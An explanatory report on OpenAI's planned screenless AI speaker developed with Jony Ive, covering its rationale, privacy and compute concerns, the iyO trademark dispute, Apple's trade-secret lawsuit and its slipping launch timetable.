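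Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes a similar argument about people. In July 2026 he predicted that voice would be "the interface of the future" and that clicking and typing would prove temporary. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, sees his point but doubts that speech can replace typing for detailed editing, research or code review. OpenAI added a voice model to its desktop app on the day Brockman spoke, so people can already talk to ChatGPT on their own computers.

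The better argument for new hardware is that it could give the AI more information about its user. Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and iPhone at Apple, says OpenAI has to build its own products because it can't get enough "contextual information out of the phone". He means information from sensors such as microphones, cameras and GPS, which Apple restricts for privacy reasons, according to Sen in *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device*. OpenAI told its employees that the speaker might observe what a user was doing and suggest going to bed early before a morning meeting. An iPhone app can use the camera and microphone with permission, but Apple makes it hard for an app to monitor a room all day. Altman denies that Apple's privacy policy is the reason for the device.

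OpenAI also has a commercial reason to build its own device. It reaches most people through phones and computers controlled by other companies, including Apple and Google, which have their own AI assistants. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to gain more control over the user's experience. With its own device, OpenAI could keep customers even when a rival's model was just as good, though those customers might prefer to be able to switch.

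Ive has a more personal motive. Clive Grinyer, an old friend and former colleague, thinks Ive feels some responsibility for what the iPhone did to people's attention. A device without a screen would at least remove the endless scrolling. But the speaker reportedly has a personality and parts that move by themselves to make it seem alive, which people might also find hard to ignore.

### Objections to the device

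The most obvious reason to doubt that the device will succeed is that earlier AI gadgets failed. Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, raised $241 million for an AI pin that clipped to the user's shirt. Reviewers disliked it, and Humane stopped selling it in 2025 after HP bought the company's assets, as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman had backed Humane. The Rabbit r1, a small handheld assistant, also failed.

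OpenAI has better models than Humane had and a much larger audience, with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026), few rivals can match the combination of that audience and Ive's record. A smart speaker is also a more familiar product than a pin, though this means competing with Amazon, Google and Apple. These advantages should persuade many people to try the device, but they don't show that it will be useful enough to keep.

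Privacy is a harder problem, because the same qualities would make the device both helpful and intrusive. According to The Information, the speaker will have a camera and recognise faces. Altman said in November 2025 that users would come to trust it and that it would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". Gary Sheng, who runs an AI agency, replied that "a beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit". Visitors may not even know the device is there, let alone have agreed to it.

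Elena Wagenmans' company, TAYA, reduces the risk by leaving an always-on mode out of its AI necklace, so the wearer decides when it listens. OpenAI could do the same, or process most of the sound and video inside the device and delete it immediately. But a speaker that listens only when its owner presses a button can't detect that the owner is staying up late. OpenAI hasn't announced which compromise it will choose.

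Phones may also make the device unnecessary. Most people already carry a phone with cameras and microphones all day. PhoneArena doubted in 2025 that many people would want another device besides their phone and laptop, particularly one without a screen. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, argues that only a smartphone can capture everything about a user's situation, including location, activity and messages.

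Fadell's point about Apple's restrictions is the best reply to PhoneArena, but it isn't a reply to Kuo's view that OpenAI should make the phone itself. OpenAI may agree with Kuo. He reported in 2026 that it was developing an "AI agent phone", with mass production in the first half of 2027 and perhaps 30 million shipped by the end of 2028, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. According to Wright, Altman had said before the io deal that he had no interest in competing with smartphones, so a phone would be a considerable change of plan.

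### The computing power it would need

An always-on device could also be expensive to run, and this is its main link to OpenAI's data centres. The speaker is too small to contain the computers that run a leading model, so it would have to send difficult requests to a data centre. Windows Central reported that Altman had admitted OpenAI was struggling to find enough computing power even for ChatGPT, which made the device harder to develop.

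Suppose OpenAI sold 100 million devices and each owner talked to one for half an hour a day. On average, about two million conversations would be going on at once. If one of the chips planned for Abu Dhabi could handle 100 conversations at a time, OpenAI would need about 21,000 chips, a fifth of the number the first 200 MW could power. If every device instead sent sound and video to a data centre for 16 hours a day, and each chip still handled 100 devices at a time, OpenAI would need about 670,000 chips, more than the 500,000 or so the full gigawatt could power.

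One hundred conversations per chip is only a guess, and OpenAI would need spare capacity for busy evenings. But however many conversations a chip can handle, constant analysis would take 32 times as much computing as half an hour of conversation. The obvious solution is to have a small program on the device detect when something is worth sending. GSMinfo reports that analysts expect OpenAI to move some of ChatGPT's work onto users' devices eventually. This would also help with privacy.

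There is no evidence that OpenAI planned the Abu Dhabi site for the device. Wright covers both May deals in one article but doesn't connect them. Speakers sold in the United States would probably use American data centres, which are closer to the users and will have far more capacity. The device and OpenAI's American data centres may share a manufacturer, however. Jacobs writes in *OpenAI just confirmed its first hardware prototype, built with Jony Ive* that the Taiwanese company Foxconn is working with OpenAI on equipment for the data centres. Sen cites a report that OpenAI has also moved production of its first device to Foxconn to release it sooner.

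### The dispute over the name "io"

On 9 June 2025 a start-up called iyO sued OpenAI, io, Altman and Ive over the name "io", which sounds the same as "iyO". iyO was developing a $999 custom-fitted earpiece that lets people use AI by talking. The company claimed "reverse confusion", in which customers of an older, smaller brand think they are dealing with a famous newcomer. On 20 June Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name for similar products, and OpenAI removed the name from its website.

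The case forced OpenAI to disclose more about the device than it had told the public. Tan said in a court declaration that the prototype in the video was "not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device", 9to5Mac reported. The design wasn't final, and the device was at least a year from going on sale. Kuo had predicted in May that people would be able to wear it round their necks.

OpenAI's filings also describe its earlier dealings with iyO. BGR's *Io's Mysterious ChatGPT Device Won't Be A Wearable* reports that iyO's earpiece failed repeatedly in demonstrations and that its chief executive, Jason Rugolo, offered to sell the company for $200 million. Tan declined the offer. But emails showed that io's staff had been interested in custom earpieces, and the appeal court noted that io had called its product "competitive" with iyO's.

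The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in December 2025, but stressed in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025) that it covered only products similar to iyO's "audio computer". OpenAI decided in early February 2026 to drop the name altogether and asked Thompson to end the restriction.

Thompson imposed a longer-lasting ban instead. In her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 23 April, she found that OpenAI had stopped using the name only after iyO sued and might start again. OpenAI's promise also appeared to last only until January 2027, about a month before the device might go on sale. She had called this a "red flag" at a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

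iyO had commissioned a survey to show that people would confuse the brands. About 62% of respondents did, 24 percentage points more than in a comparison group. OpenAI reasonably objected that the survey left out OpenAI's name and logo, which real customers would probably see, but Thompson didn't have to decide at this stage how accurate the survey was.

The ban applies to the name, so OpenAI can still build and sell the device under another one. In March 2026 iyO also accused OpenAI and Tan of stealing trade secrets, according to MacTech (2026). That claim could cause OpenAI more trouble. When Fortune (2025) covered the first order, the trial was due to begin in January 2028.

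### Apple's lawsuit

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and another former Apple employee, but not Ive. It alleges that the defendants took confidential information about its suppliers and unreleased products, and that Tan used job interviews to get secrets out of Apple's staff. It also says that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. In September it told the court that Apple had failed to show that its former employees stole anything, and called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making".

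Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, thinks the case is more likely to slow and reshape the project than to end it. OpenAI might have to replace a supplier, for example, or redo some engineering. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg believes the suit is already causing delays, because Apple engineers have become reluctant to interview at OpenAI and suppliers are wary.

### The launch date and the present plan

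The device's expected date has slipped from late 2026 to 2027, although some of the apparent changes come from confusing the unveiling with the start of sales.

| Date of statement | Who made it | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Altman, to staff | First device released by late 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | Tang Tan, in court | Prototype at least a year from sale |
| November 2025 | Ive | Unveiling within two years |
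| January 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI | "On track" for an unveiling in the second half of 2026 |
| February 2026 | Peter Welinder, OpenAI, in court | No shipments before the end of February 2027 |
| July 2026 | Brockman | "Soon" |

Ive gave his estimate in an interview covered by Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025), and Lehane gave his in Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Welinder, a vice president, made his statement under oath. T3's *Sir Jony Ive's OpenAI device gets a tentative release date* explains that Welinder's statement doesn't contradict Lehane's, because OpenAI could show the device in 2026 and start shipping it the next year. But OpenAI also told the court that it had not yet made any packaging or marketing material, according to MacRumors (2026).

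OpenAI hasn't fully explained the delay. Windows Central cites a report that blamed problems with privacy, computing power and the device's personality, which presumably means how and when it should speak.

The reported product is now a portable speaker with a camera and a rechargeable battery. People will be able to carry it between rooms, use it to control lights and other appliances, and ask it to play music or answer messages. Gurman described it in July 2026, and MacRumors gives an expected launch of early 2027. This fits most of what Altman told his staff, though a home speaker sounds bigger than a pocket device. A person familiar with the plans told Forlini and Herrera that the design was final. OpenAI is also developing smart glasses and a lamp, but may cancel them.

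Brockman confirmed very little of this when the journalist Joanna Stern interviewed him in July. He said OpenAI was building "a family of devices" but wouldn't say what the first one was. When she asked whether it needed a screen, he said "we'll just have to see", according to T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show*. Sen still described the device as in development in late November. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet Lehane's date for the unveiling, but has already ruled out the release date Altman gave his staff.
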